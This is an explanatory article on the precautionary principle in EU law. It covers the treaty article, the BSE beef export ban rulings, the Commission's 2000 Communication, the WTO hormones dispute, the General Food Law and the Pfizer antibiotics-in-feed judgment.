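# The precautionary principle in EU law: the treaty article, the 2000 Communication and the case law

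## The treaty article and the mad cow disease rulings

The precautionary principle is a rule of European Union law that allows public authorities to take protective measures against a risk while scientists are uncertain whether the risk exists or how large it is. Authorities have relied on it to restrict beef, animal feed, medicines and pesticides. The EU treaties name the principle once, in the article on environmental policy, and do not define it. Most of its content comes from a policy paper that the European Commission issued in February 2000 and from the judgments of the EU courts.

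The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation. Ministers from the national governments adopt it in the Council, now usually together with the elected European Parliament. Much legislation leaves technical or urgent decisions to the Commission. Before making them, the Commission must submit a draft to a committee of national officials.

Two courts in Luxembourg review EU measures. The General Court, called the Court of First Instance until 2009, hears most challenges by companies and associations. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, hears appeals from the General Court and answers questions from national courts. It also decides infringement proceedings, in which the Commission accuses a member state of breaking EU law. In the 1990s it also heard member states' challenges to EU measures. Anyone who wants an EU court to strike down a measure brings an action for annulment,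 normally within two months. Before the Court of Justice rules, one of its Advocates General may give an independent, non-binding opinion.

Where a decision rests on a complex scientific evaluation, neither court repeats the scientific work. Both look for a manifest error of assessment (a plain mistake in the authority's judgment) or a misuse of powers (acting for a purpose other than the one the authority gave). They also require measures to be proportionate, which means that a measure must suit its aim, go no further than necessary and not impose excessive burdens.

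The decision under review has two parts, risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment is the scientific estimate of how likely and how serious a harm is. Risk management is the political choice of what to do about it, which includes setting the level of protection, meaning how much risk the responsible authority decides society should bear. Two governments can accept the same assessment and still disagree about a ban. *Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Regulation* (Szawlowska, 2004) gives the usual reason for not leaving risk management to scientists alone, which is that experts do not answer to the public for the level of risk they accept.

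### From Article 130r to Article 191

The Single European Act of 1986 added an article on environmental action, Article 130r, to the treaty of the European Community, the EU's predecessor. The article provided for preventive action but did not mention precaution until the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 added the precautionary principle. It became Article 174 of the EC Treaty when the Treaty of Amsterdam renumbered the articles in 1999, and it has been Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009.

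Under paragraph 2, EU environmental policy must aim at a high level of protection and rest on the precautionary principle, alongside the principles of preventive action, of repairing environmental damage at its source and of making the polluter pay. Lawyers usually distinguish prevention, which deals with hazards that science has established, from precaution, which deals with hazards it has not. Under paragraph 3, the EU must take several factors into account when it prepares its policy, including the available scientific and technical data, conditions in the different regions, economic and social development, and the potential benefits and costs of action or lack of action. The article does not specify how much evidence an authority needs before it acts, or how it should weigh an uncertain harm against a known cost.

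The idea is older than the treaty text. Ferri, in *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies* (2025), traces it to the law of some European states, Germany in particular, and then to international environmental law. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, also from 1992, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage are not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. The EU article does not require the threatened damage to be serious or irreversible, nor does it strictly require measures to be cost-effective.

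By then the Court of Justice had already reached precautionary results in food cases, without any treaty text on precaution. In *Eyssen* (1981) it accepted a Dutch ban on an antibiotic used to preserve cheese, although research on the danger was inconclusive. *Sandoz* (1983) concerned national authorisation schemes for food with added vitamins. The Court held that each member state could decide how much to protect its population, taking into account what that population ate, as long as the science remained uncertain and the EU had not fully harmonised the rules. In *Melkunie* (1984), on micro-organisms in pasteurised milk products, it accepted limits that protected only some particularly sensitive consumers. Ferri reads these judgments as generally deferential to authorities that invoke precaution. That deference depended on the absence of harmonised EU rules, a condition that would count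 against France in 2001.

### The export ban of March 1996

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a degenerative brain disease of cattle that was first identified in the United Kingdom in 1986. It probably came from cattle feed containing the remains of sheep with scrapie, a related disease. The infection incubates for several years, and at the time no test could detect it in a living animal during that period. The UK banned ruminant protein in ruminant feed in 1988 and the sale of the offal most likely to carry the infection in 1989. The Commission also restricted British exports of live cattle and beef.

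The Court of Justice's judgment in *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998) describes what happened next. On 20 March 1996 the UK government's independent scientific advisers, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee, reported ten cases of a variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, in people under 42. They had no direct evidence of a link with BSE but, without a credible alternative, considered exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban "the most likely explanation at present". The same day the British agriculture minister banned the sale for human consumption of meat from cattle over 30 months old. Several other countries stopped importing British beef.

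On 22 March the EU's Scientific Veterinary Committee concluded that the available data could not prove that BSE could pass to humans. Because transmission was possible, the committee recommended extending the new British rules on deboning carcasses to trade between member states, and taking measures on meat and bone meal in feed. One member added a statement that the data on muscle meat came from only nine cattle and could not justify confidence that such meat was safe. On 24 March the British advisers repeated their recommendations and stressed that they could not confirm a causal link.

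None of these recommendations was for an export ban, although Tesauro (1997) recorded in *Opinion of Advocate General Tesauro* that the veterinary committee would welcome any Community measure against the disease. The European Commission imposed a ban on 27 March. Its *Commission Decision of 27 March 1996* (1996) prohibited the UK from exporting live cattle, semen, embryos, beef, a wide range of derived products, and meat and bone meal to other member states and the rest of the world. The Commission reasoned that no definitive position on transmission to humans was possible, that a risk could not be excluded, and that the uncertainty had seriously worried consumers. It extended the ban beyond the EU so that British beef could not return through other countries. It presented the ban as a temporary emergency measure and promised an inspection, further scientific study and a review.

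Two veterinary directives of 1989 and 1990 gave the Commission the power to do this. Tesauro explained that they allowed it to adopt "the necessary measures" against a serious hazard to health if the Standing Veterinary Committee, where the member states vote, approved the draft. Otherwise the draft went to the Council. The committee approved this draft.

The UK asked the Court to suspend the ban until judgment. The UK valued the previous year's exports of cattle, beef and related products at more than 840 million ECU, the accounting unit that preceded the euro, and said that losses could exceed 1.2 billion a year. The Court of Justice (1996) refused on 12 July. Its order cites extensive evidence that British controls had worked badly. In September 1995, 48 per cent of slaughterhouses were failing to comply fully with the law. More than 23,000 confirmed cases had occurred in animals born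 after the feed ban, and the UK did not dispute that nobody could identify the herd of origin for 11,000 infected animals. The Commission had already relaxed the export ban in June, lifting it unconditionally for semen and on conditions for gelatin and tallow.

### What the Court decided in 1998

The Court of Justice ruled on the ban in two cases on 5 May 1998. In C-180/96, the UK sought to have the ban annulled. C-157/96, *The Queen v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1998), began in the High Court in London, where the National Farmers' Union and nine businesses contested the national measures that enforced the ban. The High Court asked the Court of Justice whether the ban was valid. The Court of Justice rejected both challenges for largely the same reasons.

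The UK first argued that nothing had triggered the emergency powers. The directives referred to an "outbreak" of a disease or other cause likely to be a serious hazard, whereas BSE was ten years old and the existing measures already assumed that it might infect people. The Court of Justice answered that the directives were meant to permit rapid intervention, and that barring the Commission from reacting to significant new information about an old disease would defeat that purpose. The advisers' statement was such information, because a link between BSE and the human disease had "ceased to be a theoretical hypothesis and had become a possibility".

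The judgment is less clear about how strong the new information had to be. A few paragraphs after using the word "possibility", the judges wrote that the new information had established a "probable link". A probable link requires more evidence than a possibility, but the Court did not choose between the two standards because the facts met both. The General Court returned to the point in *Pfizer* in 2002, when it ruled out measures based on a purely hypothetical risk.

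The UK also alleged a misuse of powers. It pointed to the Commission's mention of worried consumers and argued that the ban's real aim was to rescue the beef market. The Court read the preamble as a whole and found that the Commission had imposed the ban out of concern that the disease could spread to humans.

Proportionality was the more serious objection. BSE cases were falling sharply, so the earlier measures seemed to be working. Before the ban, the only live cattle the UK could still export were calves under six months old whose mothers were not known or suspected to have BSE. Research had found no detectable infectivity in muscle meat, even from sick animals. The UK proposed less restrictive alternatives, including an EU-wide ban on the riskiest tissues and a ban on meat from British cattle over 30 months old.

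The Court of Justice set out the full proportionality test, including the rule that an authority must choose the least onerous of several suitable measures. It added that in agricultural policy it would interfere only with a measure that was "manifestly inappropriate". It then said, in a sentence that later cases repeat, that the institutions "may take protective measures without having to wait" until it is clear whether a danger to human health is real and how large it is.

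The judges applied this product by product. For calves, scientists had not settled whether cows passed BSE to their offspring, and without a system for tagging cattle and controlling their movements, nobody could be sure that a given mother was healthy. For beef, inspectors had begun unannounced visits only in May 1995 and had found a significant proportion of slaughterhouses breaking the rules. Meat also always retains some nervous and lymphatic tissue. For semen and embryos, it was enough that, when the Commission acted, nobody had definitively ruled out transmission from parent to offspring. The later lifting of the ban on semen did not count against it because, as Tesauro had argued, lifting a measure does not show that it was unnecessary.

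Two features of this reasoning matter for later disputes. First, the Court treated doubt about whether controls worked as doubt about the risk itself. Much of the uncertainty concerned British enforcement and record-keeping, and only some of it concerned the biology of the disease. Second, the Court relied on the ban being temporary and on the promised review, but its discussion of proportionality did not estimate what the ban cost farmers and exporters. The test the judges had recited requires that a measure's disadvantages not be disproportionate to its aims. They applied it by citing the seriousness of the risk and the urgency of the situation.

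The Court supported its central sentence by citing Article 130r, which makes protecting human health an aim of environmental policy and requires a high level of protection. From paragraph 2 of that article, it mentioned preventive action and the duty to integrate environmental protection into other policies. The phrase "precautionary principle" does not appear in the Court's reasoning, although that paragraph had included the principle since the Maastricht Treaty.

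Most commentators see the precautionary principle in the rulings, although one could read them as ordinary deference to the Commission under two broadly worded farming directives. Ferri calls the UK case the first real implementation of the principle in the Court's case law and agrees with other scholars that the reasoning contains it implicitly. The text supports this view. Its central sentence matches the principle in substance and refers to "the institutions" in general, and the judges did not need an environmental article to interpret veterinary directives. The Commission took the same view in its 2000 Communication, which relies on the rulings. On this reading, the principle had extended from the environment to human health. The institutions "may" act there under the principle, and the Court did not have to decide whether they could ever be obliged to.

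### France's refusal to reopen its market

*Council Decision of 16 March 1998* (Council of the European Union, 1998) replaced the original ban seven weeks before the judgment and allowed exports of some beef from certified herds in Northern Ireland. In November 1998 the Commission added a Date-Based Export Scheme for the whole of the UK. It covered meat from animals that were between six and 30 months old, had a complete identification record, and had mothers that lived for at least six months after the birth and had shown no sign of BSE. Exports could start on 1 August 1999.

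France kept its import ban. In September 1999 the French food safety agency (AFSSA) advised that cattle might catch BSE by a third route besides feed and their mothers, and that no data yet confirmed the criteria of the scheme. The Commission referred this opinion to the EU's Scientific Steering Committee. A specialist group considered it first but could not agree. The committee found no reason to change its advice, because British cases were still declining, with no sign of a new route of infection, and it considered the risk from meat under the scheme comparable to that in other member states. On 17 November the Commission opened infringement proceedings with a formal notice to France. In December AFSSA still saw risks that were "plausible but not currently quantifiable", and the French government announced that it could not lift the ban. The Commission took the case to the Court in January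 2000.

In *Commission v France* (2001), the Court of Justice treated France's doubts about the scheme as an argument, based on the precautionary principle, that the decision behind the scheme was unlawful, and did not compare the two scientific opinions. A member state cannot use such an argument as a defence when the Commission sues it for failing to carry out a decision addressed to it, because the treaty provides separate actions for challenging decisions. France had missed the time limit for seeking annulment, and in 2000 the Court had dismissed its late action as manifestly inadmissible. The Court added then that a state which believes new evidence obliges the Commission to adopt a fresh decision should sue the Commission for failure to act.

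France nevertheless won part of the case. The scheme depended on officials being able to trace meat to the point of sale and recall it, and in July 1999 no binding EU rules fully guaranteed this. The outcome differed according to the goods and the claim:

| Claim against France | Result |
|---|---|
| Refusing correctly marked or labelled meat under the scheme | Breach, but only after 30 December 1999 |
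| Refusing meat cut, processed or rewrapped in another member state and sent on without a distinct mark | Dismissed |
| Separate breach of the free movement of goods | Dismissed |
| Breach of the duty to cooperate in good faith | Dismissed |

The date is the deadline the Commission had set for compliance. The Court of Justice gave France until then because the tracing obligations had been unclear until November 1999, and it ordered the Commission to pay a third of the costs.

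Advocate General Mischo had gone further. He thought a state could not rely on its own scientific body once the EU committee had examined and rejected that body's objections, unless the state proved that the committee had malfunctioned. Szawlowska criticises the Court for avoiding this question of whose scientific opinion prevails. She also reports a French view that the government would have done better to invoke the precautionary principle before the judges, which seems doubtful. The Court named the principle when it described the French argument, and the obstacle was procedural, so a fuller plea on precaution would have received the same answer.

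A government that distrusts an EU safety decision must therefore challenge it in time or press for its amendment, and comply in the meantime. Member states keep the freedom recognised in *Sandoz* in fields the EU has not harmonised. Within harmonised fields, France could hold back only those goods for which traceability, one of the scheme's own safety conditions, was not working. The Court did not decide whether AFSSA was right about a third route of infection. For later conflicts of that kind, a 2002 regulation requires the European Food Safety Authority and the national body to resolve their disagreement or publish a joint account of it. Szawlowska points out that the regulation does not give the European body the final word.

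## The Commission's 2000 Communication

While France was still refusing to allow imports of British beef in late 1999, the Commission was preparing guidelines on when such caution is justified. It adopted them on 2 February 2000 as the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle*.

In a resolution of 13 April 1999, the Council urged the Commission to be even more determined to follow the precautionary principle in its proposals, and to develop "clear and effective guidelines" for applying it. The Commission also had public opinion in mind. Its press release, *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000), attributed a recent loss of public confidence to decisions, and failures to decide, that lacked full scientific support.

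### The hormones dispute

Trade was a further concern. The European Community banned the sale and import of meat from animals treated with certain growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). They relied on the WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement), which covers measures to protect food safety and animal and plant health. The agreement normally requires governments to base these measures on a risk assessment, but Article 5.7 allows provisional measures where the scientific evidence is insufficient.

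The Community did not invoke that exception. It argued that the precautionary principle was a general rule of customary international law, or at least a general principle of law, and that it should guide the reading of the ordinary rules on risk assessment. According to the WTO Appellate Body's report, the panel that first heard the case replied that the principle could not override the explicit wording of those rules. In January 1998 the Appellate Body upheld the finding that the ban was unlawful. According to *EC – Hormones*, a one-page summary of the case, this was because a measure must have a "rational relationship" to a risk assessment, and the Community had not based the ban on one.

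The Community won on some points. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding that the ban amounted to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade, partly because the anxieties about hormones were genuine. It also confirmed that governments may choose a higher level of protection than international standards imply, and that precaution may be relevant outside Article 5.7.

In March 1998 the European Parliament urged the Commission to prepare for more WTO challenges by asking its scientific committees for full arguments based on precaution. One of the Commission's aims in its 2000 Communication was to prevent the use of the principle as "a disguised form of protectionism".

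The EU later defended its hormone rules on grounds much closer to Article 5.7. TheCattleSite's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* reports that the EU permanently banned one hormone, oestradiol-17β, because of substantial evidence that it causes cancer. It provisionally restricted five others under the precautionary principle, because the evidence suggested harm but did not allow an accurate estimate of the risk. The change did not end the dispute, and European exports still faced American and Canadian sanctions in November 2008, according to a WTO news item (2008).

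### Status and scope

The Communication is guidance on how the Commission applies the precautionary principle or intends to apply it. The Commission wrote that the document does not modify the treaty or EU legislation and is not the final word on the subject.

The Commission was more assertive about scope. Relying on the BSE rulings, it treated precaution as a general principle that covers human, animal and plant health as well as the environment. Its further claim that precaution is a "full-fledged and general principle of international law" is harder to defend. *Innovation, precaution, and sustainable development in EU environmental law* (Reins and Ala-Lahti, 2025) describes the principle's international status as disputed, and the Appellate Body had cited scholars on both sides.

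### From a suspected harm to a decision

The procedure starts when someone identifies a possible harm from a product, process or phenomenon. Scientists then evaluate the risk as completely as the data allow. They identify the agent that may cause the harm, describe how severe its effects are and at what dose they occur, estimate how likely people or the environment are to be exposed to it, and combine these findings into an estimate of the risk. The Commission accepted that gaps in the data may prevent scientists from completing these steps, but it expected them to attempt them before anyone acts.

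The scientists should also state what they do not know. Where possible, their report should explain how reliable the assessment is, which assumptions fill the gaps and what further research would help. Decision-makers should take account of a minority view if the scientists who hold it are credible and reputable. Here the Commission cited the Appellate Body's remark in the hormones case that disagreement among qualified scientists may itself indicate uncertainty.

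The Commission distinguished the precautionary principle, which belongs to risk management, from the caution scientists apply in risk assessment. Toxicologists routinely allow for uncertainty, for example by applying a safety factor when they set an acceptable daily intake. The precautionary principle becomes relevant when the data are too poor for such techniques or when scientists suspect a cause but have not demonstrated it. The separation is useful in practice because cautious assumptions add up. The Commission acknowledged in an annex that accumulating worst-case hypotheses exaggerates the real risk, although it gives some assurance against underestimating it.

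Decision-makers then consider whether there are reasonable grounds for concern that the effects may be inconsistent with the chosen level of protection. Scientists supply the grounds, but the Commission called the choice of an acceptable risk "eminently political". Decision-makers should consider what could happen if they do nothing, say openly whether they are waiting for more data, and involve interested parties as early as possible. They should not use a lack of proof of cause and effect to justify inaction.

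The Commission wrote that decision-makers who face an unacceptable risk, scientific uncertainty and public concern have "a duty to find answers", but it accepted that doing nothing may be an answer. The duty is therefore mainly procedural. An authority has to examine the problem and reach a reasoned decision, but it does not have to adopt a measure. If it acts, it can choose a ban or another binding rule, or it can fund research or warn the public. The last two options may leave a court with no legal act to review.

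### The conditions on measures

A precautionary measure must meet five conditions, which apply to every risk management measure. The Commission listed them to make clear that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring them.

Proportionality means fitting the measure to the chosen level of protection. An authority should consider less restrictive options that protect equally well, such as tighter controls, provisional limits, advice to vulnerable groups or a safer substitute. It must not aim at zero risk, which rarely exists. A total ban is still sometimes the only adequate response, for instance when nobody can identify a safe limit for a dangerous substance. The authority must also consider delayed harm, because preventing an effect that appears 20 years after exposure requires acting at the time of exposure, when the evidence is weakest.

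Non-discrimination means treating comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless there are objective grounds for doing otherwise. An authority may not arbitrarily treat a product more strictly because of its geographical origin. Consistency means that a measure should be similar in nature and scope to those already taken in equivalent areas where the scientific data are complete, so that uncertainty alone does not lead to harsher treatment than a known danger would.

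The authority must also compare the short-term and long-term benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting. It should include an economic analysis where appropriate and feasible, but also consider how well each option works and whether the public accepts it. The Commission ranked health above economic interests, writing in the summary that health "takes precedence" over economic considerations and in the main text that it has "greater weight", a phrase from a 1999 court order. Precedence suggests that costs can never prevail, whereas greater weight could allow a very large cost to outweigh a small gain in safety.

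The last condition requires an authority to re-examine a precautionary measure as knowledge grows, and to keep it only while the data remain incomplete or inconclusive and the risk is still too high for society to bear. The Commission called such measures provisional, but tied their duration to scientific progress rather than a date. A fixed expiry date could end the protection before scientists had learned anything new. But without one, a provisional ban can last indefinitely if nobody does the research, so the Commission also called for continued research and regular scientific monitoring.

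Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement works in a similar way. In a later dispute over Japanese rules on agricultural products, the Appellate Body identified four requirements, all of which a government must meet:

- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The government bases its measure on the pertinent information that is available.
- It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective risk assessment.
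- It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The length of a reasonable period depends on the case, including how hard the missing information is to obtain. The Commission interpreted the period as covering both the research and a new risk evaluation, and ruled out budget constraints and political priorities as excuses for excessive delay. It added that environmental measures outside the SPS Agreement might need somewhat different principles.

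### Who must produce the evidence

EU law requires medicines, pesticides and food additives to be approved before sale. The Commission described this as one way of applying the precautionary principle, in which the legislator treats a substance as hazardous until the company shows otherwise. The company therefore pays for the research. The legislator cannot lawfully approve the substance, except for tests, while the risk to human health is too uncertain to evaluate.

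Most products do not need approval before they are sold, and users, consumer groups or public authorities may have to demonstrate that they are dangerous. A precautionary measure can shift that burden to the producer or importer, but the Commission wanted authorities to decide this case by case rather than as a general rule.

An imaginary preservative for fruit juice illustrates the difference. One study has found liver damage in rats, two others have found none, and nobody knows how much of the preservative young children consume. Suppose the law requires no approval and the juice is already on sale. Scientists review the three studies but cannot find a dose below which no damage occurs, so they tell the minister that they cannot set an acceptable daily intake. The minister has to decide whether a possible risk to children's livers fits the country's chosen level of protection.

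The minister could fund a study and wait. A warning to parents or a provisional limit would restrict trade less than a suspension of sales, but might not protect children enough because no safe dose is known. A suspension would have to cover domestic and imported juice alike, and should be comparable to the treatment of well-studied preservatives with similar effects. The minister would also have to consider the harm a suspension might cause, such as illness from spoiled juice. The suspension could last until new studies resolved the question, and the minister could require the manufacturer to provide them.

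Now suppose the law requires prior approval. The company submits the same three studies, and the scientists reach the same conclusion. The same uncertainty that allowed the minister to wait in the first case now requires the authority to refuse approval. The authority does not have to prove a danger or design a ban, and the company must do the missing research if it wants to sell the preservative.

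### Article 7 of the General Food Law

Two years later the EU made part of this guidance binding for food and animal feed in *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002*, known as the General Food Law, which applies to both national and EU measures. According to its preamble, a uniform basis for using the precautionary principle was necessary because uses of the principle had created barriers to trade in food within the EU.

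Under Article 7, authorities must first assess the available information. If they identify possible harmful effects on health but scientific uncertainty persists, they "may" adopt the provisional measures necessary for the EU's chosen level of protection. *The Impact of the Definition of the Precautionary Principle in EU Food Law*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, describes this as the first legal definition of the principle for all EU food law, and argues that other provisions of the regulation narrow its scope. Article 7 combines ideas from the Communication with wording close to the SPS Agreement:

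| | Communication | SPS Article 5.7 | Article 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Environment; human, animal and plant health | Food safety; animal and plant health | Health, within food and feed law |
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Insufficient scientific evidence | Possible harm to health and continuing uncertainty |
| Effect on trade | Consider less restrictive options with equal protection | No separate rule | No more restrictive than the level of protection requires |
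| Costs | Compare action with inaction; health outranks economic interests | No rule | Consider technical and economic feasibility and other legitimate factors |
| New evidence | Continue research; producers may have to supply it | The government must seek it | No rule on who supplies it |
| Review | As science develops | Within a reasonable period | Within a reasonable period, depending on the risk and the information needed |

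Article 7 does not repeat the rule that health outranks economic interests, but its text gives little support to the argument that feasibility therefore carries more weight in food law. Authorities still measure each restriction against the high level of health protection that the EU has chosen, so feasibility matters mainly in choosing between measures that achieve it. Article 7 also has no separate conditions of non-discrimination and consistency, although the preamble commits the EU to applying its level of protection without discrimination.

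### Criticisms and replies

Agence Europe's *In a memorandum, the EEB sets out its concept of "precautionary principle"* (2000) reports that the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental organisations, urged the Commission in January 2000, before the Communication appeared, not to limit the principle for financial reasons. The Commission responded by defining costs broadly and ranking health above them. This only partly addressed the concern, because the Commission still had to examine costs, and companies later used that requirement against it in pesticide litigation.

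The political scientist Giandomenico Majone criticised the principle from the opposite direction in 2002. He argued that sufficient and insufficient knowledge are points on a continuum, so no clear line separates ordinary risk assessment from precaution. He also feared that attention to uncertain dangers would distort regulatory priorities and that governments would use the principle for protectionism. The conditions on measures address the last two objections, at least formally, by requiring a comparison of costs and forbidding discrimination. His first objection is harder to answer, because the Commission never specified how much uncertainty is enough to invoke the principle.

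That gap also led to later calls for a review. In 2014 Ragnar Löfstedt, a scholar of risk management, argued that a formal review of the principle was long overdue. Ferri finds it understandable that scholars wanted a thorough analysis of how authorities use the principle and how they should use it. According to the European Parliament's *The precautionary principle*, most experts agree that the principle does not call for any specific measure, such as a ban, but disagree about how to determine when precautionary measures should apply. The Commission had anticipated the complaint in 2000, when it compared precaution to proportionality, another general notion that decision-makers and courts define through use. Ferri agrees that the case law is now considerably more detailed than the legislation. But courts rule only on decisions that somebody challenges, so their judgments cannot replace a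 review of everyday practice.

Industry proposed a counterweight, the "innovation principle". In October 2013 the European Risk Forum, an industry group, sent EU leaders an open letter asking them to assess and address the effect on innovation whenever they consider policy or regulatory decisions. *The innovation principle is a regulatory Trojan horse from the industry*, by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, traces the idea to the German chemical industry's lobby group. The Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, argues that without such a principle lawmakers systematically consider only health and the environment. The Commission has since included the innovation principle in its internal guidance on preparing legislation, and it also appears in the preamble to the 2021 regulation on Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme.

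Reins and Ala-Lahti argue that the innovation principle is not a legal principle, because it has no basis in the treaties and no court has recognised it. They also consider it superfluous, because sustainable development, which the treaties protect, already combines economic, social and environmental aims, and precaution already governs how new products reach the market. They cite the EU chemicals regulation, under which companies may not sell a substance without safety data. They warn that some tools associated with the principle could weaken protection. For example, a clause that makes a rule expire automatically could remove a safeguard before anyone understands a technology's effects. In a 2019 study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and Felice Simonelli were more favourable and presented the innovation principle as a complement to precaution, but they too noted that it lacked a clear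 legal basis and an accepted definition.

The legal objection to the innovation principle is stronger than the claim that it is superfluous. The Communication requires authorities to consider the costs of acting, which can include the loss of a useful invention. But the Commission's guidance on innovation also directs officials to specific problems that the Communication does not mention, such as unrealistic deadlines and rules that favour one technology. The guidance can therefore serve as a checklist for drafting laws, but it gives a company no legal ground for overturning a precautionary measure.

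## Pfizer v Council and the ban on antibiotics in animal feed

The Communication was only guidance, and the BSE rulings had applied precaution without naming it in their reasoning. On 11 September 2002 the General Court set out a detailed legal test in two judgments, *Pfizer* (T-13/99) and *Alpharma* (T-70/99), both about antibiotics that farmers gave to livestock to make them grow faster. According to the court's press release, which Times Higher Education published as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the judges largely reaffirmed the principles in the Communication. They also gave such documents some legal force, because the courts check whether a disputed measure is consistent with any guidelines the institutions have published on how they will use their discretion, according to the official summary of *Alpharma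 Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002).

### The case against virginiamycin

For many years farmers had added very low doses of antibiotics to feed because treated animals reached slaughter weight sooner and on less food. Since the 1970s many scientists had warned that this could promote antibiotic resistance. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria in an animal's gut and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. If resistance then passes to bacteria in people, notably through food, doctors may lose a drug they need. In 1997 and 1998 several expert bodies, including the World Health Organization, recommended ending the practice, either at once or gradually.

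Virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced, belongs to the streptogramins, a family of antibiotics that includes human medicines. Denmark banned it in feed under a safeguard clause in the EU directive on feed additives. The clause, which the General Court quotes in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), allows a member state to provisionally suspend an authorised additive if new information, or a new evaluation of existing information, shows that the additive is dangerous.

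The Danish government relied mainly on a report by the Danish Veterinary Laboratory, which Olivier Segnana summarises in *The Precautionary Principle: New Developments in the Case Law* (2002). The laboratory argued that bacteria exposed to virginiamycin could become resistant to the other streptogramins as well, and that this resistance could spread to people. It acknowledged that Danish doctors did not yet treat patients with streptogramins, so there was no acute threat, but pointed out that this could change.

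The Commission consulted the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), its expert advisers on feed. On 10 July 1998 SCAN concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It added that nobody could make a full risk assessment without evidence of how much resistance passed from livestock. A week later Denmark submitted a new study on live rats to the Standing Committee for Feedingstuffs, which consists of representatives of the member states. According to Segnana, the study provided new evidence that streptogramin resistance could pass from animals to people. SCAN replied only that the study contained no new information.

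The Council also faced a deadline of 31 December 1998. When Sweden joined the EU, it had obtained the right to keep its own restrictions on antibiotics in feed until then, and the EU had to decide by that date on Sweden's request to change the common rules. On 17 December the Council adopted Regulation 2821/98, which withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin, bacitracin zinc, spiramycin and tylosin phosphate but left four other antibiotics on the market. Unlike those four, the banned antibiotics were either used in human medicine or related to ones that were. The preamble described the ban as an interim protective measure that the Council could reconsider after further investigations.

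Pfizer and Alpharma, the largest supplier of bacitracin zinc in Europe, sued for annulment and asked the General Court to suspend the ban until judgment. Its President refused on 30 June 1999, the day before the deadline for the ban to take effect. The Court of Justice's press release, *The President of the Court of First Instance rules that economic interests…* (1999), gives his reasons. The companies had not shown that the ban threatened their existence or would permanently damage their market shares. They could still sell the products outside the EU, and the Council was to re-examine the ban before the end of 2000. He weighed the companies' interests against the possibility, which he could not exclude, that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people, with very serious consequences. The President of the Court of Justice later upheld the order against Pfizer.

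A risk that nobody could exclude was enough to keep the ban in force until the main case was decided, but it would not have justified the ban in that judgment.

### The test and how the judges applied it

The companies argued that the Council had pursued "zero risk" and had put political expediency before science. The General Court began by confirming that the precautionary principle also applied to farming measures that protect human health, because the treaty makes environmental and health protection part of every EU policy.

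The judges then set a minimum standard of evidence. An authority does not need conclusive proof that a risk is real or how serious it would be, but the data available when it acts must adequately support the existence of the risk. It may not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. The judges ruled out hypothetical risks in this field for two reasons. Scientists can never prove that an antibiotic in feed carries no present or future risk, so a zero-risk standard would justify banning all of them. Feed additives also already needed approval before sale, which is itself a form of precaution.

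This standard partly resolves the ambiguity in the BSE rulings, which had referred to both a "possibility" and a "probable link". A possibility is enough if scientific data support it. The Council had three studies that pointed to a link between virginiamycin in feed and resistance in people. Pfizer objected that none of them was definitive. The judges replied that the Council did not have to wait for more research, let alone for patients to be harmed, because the principle would then serve no purpose.

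Before taking a precautionary measure, an authority must obtain a scientific risk assessment that is as thorough as the circumstances allow. The experts who carry it out must meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency. Precaution allows an authority to damage a company's legal position when scientific knowledge is incomplete, and the General Court treated the assessment as a safeguard against arbitrary decisions.

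The Council came closest to losing on the requirement for scientific advice. SCAN's brief reply about the rat study did not count as scientific advice, because SCAN had not followed its own rules of procedure or given reasons. Nor did the Standing Committee's discussion, because that committee is not an independent scientific body and does not publish its analyses. The Council had therefore relied on the newest evidence without an expert opinion on it. The judges said an institution may do this only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity. They found such circumstances here, because SCAN's earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments had left the institutions "sufficiently well informed" to take the study into account. This is a generous reading of "exceptional". Any institution with a large file could claim to be well informed, and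 the study was new because SCAN's July opinion had not covered it.

Pfizer's main complaint was that the Council had ignored SCAN's conclusion. The General Court held that SCAN was only an advisory body, but it set strict conditions for departing from its advice. The institution must carefully and impartially examine all relevant aspects of the case, including the committee's reasoning. It must also explain why it disagrees, and because that explanation must at least match the scientific standard of the committee's opinion, a preference for caution is not enough.

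The Council satisfied the requirement largely by using SCAN's own analysis. Both agreed that nobody knew how much resistance passed from animals to people. SCAN saw this gap as a reason not to ban virginiamycin, while the Council thought it justified acting before the answer was known. They therefore disagreed mostly about what to do under uncertainty, which is a question of risk management.

Political authorities decide how much risk is acceptable. The General Court described this as choosing a threshold for both the probability and the seriousness of harm, and said that the authority may consider whether the harm would be delayed or irreversible. Pfizer offered three reasons for thinking that the consequences would be tolerable, and the judges rejected each of them:

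| Pfizer's argument | The General Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Danish doctors had treated the relevant infections successfully | The institutions had to assess the risk for the whole Community, and resistance had appeared worldwide |
| New antibiotics could replace streptogramins | Doctors benefit from having several antibiotics, so the institutions could preserve as many as possible |
| The resistant bacteria infected only patients with weak immune systems | Protecting patients who need a particularly high level of protection is a legitimate aim |

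The judges also stressed that resistance is virtually irreversible, which explains why the Council could protect a family of drugs that doctors still rarely used.

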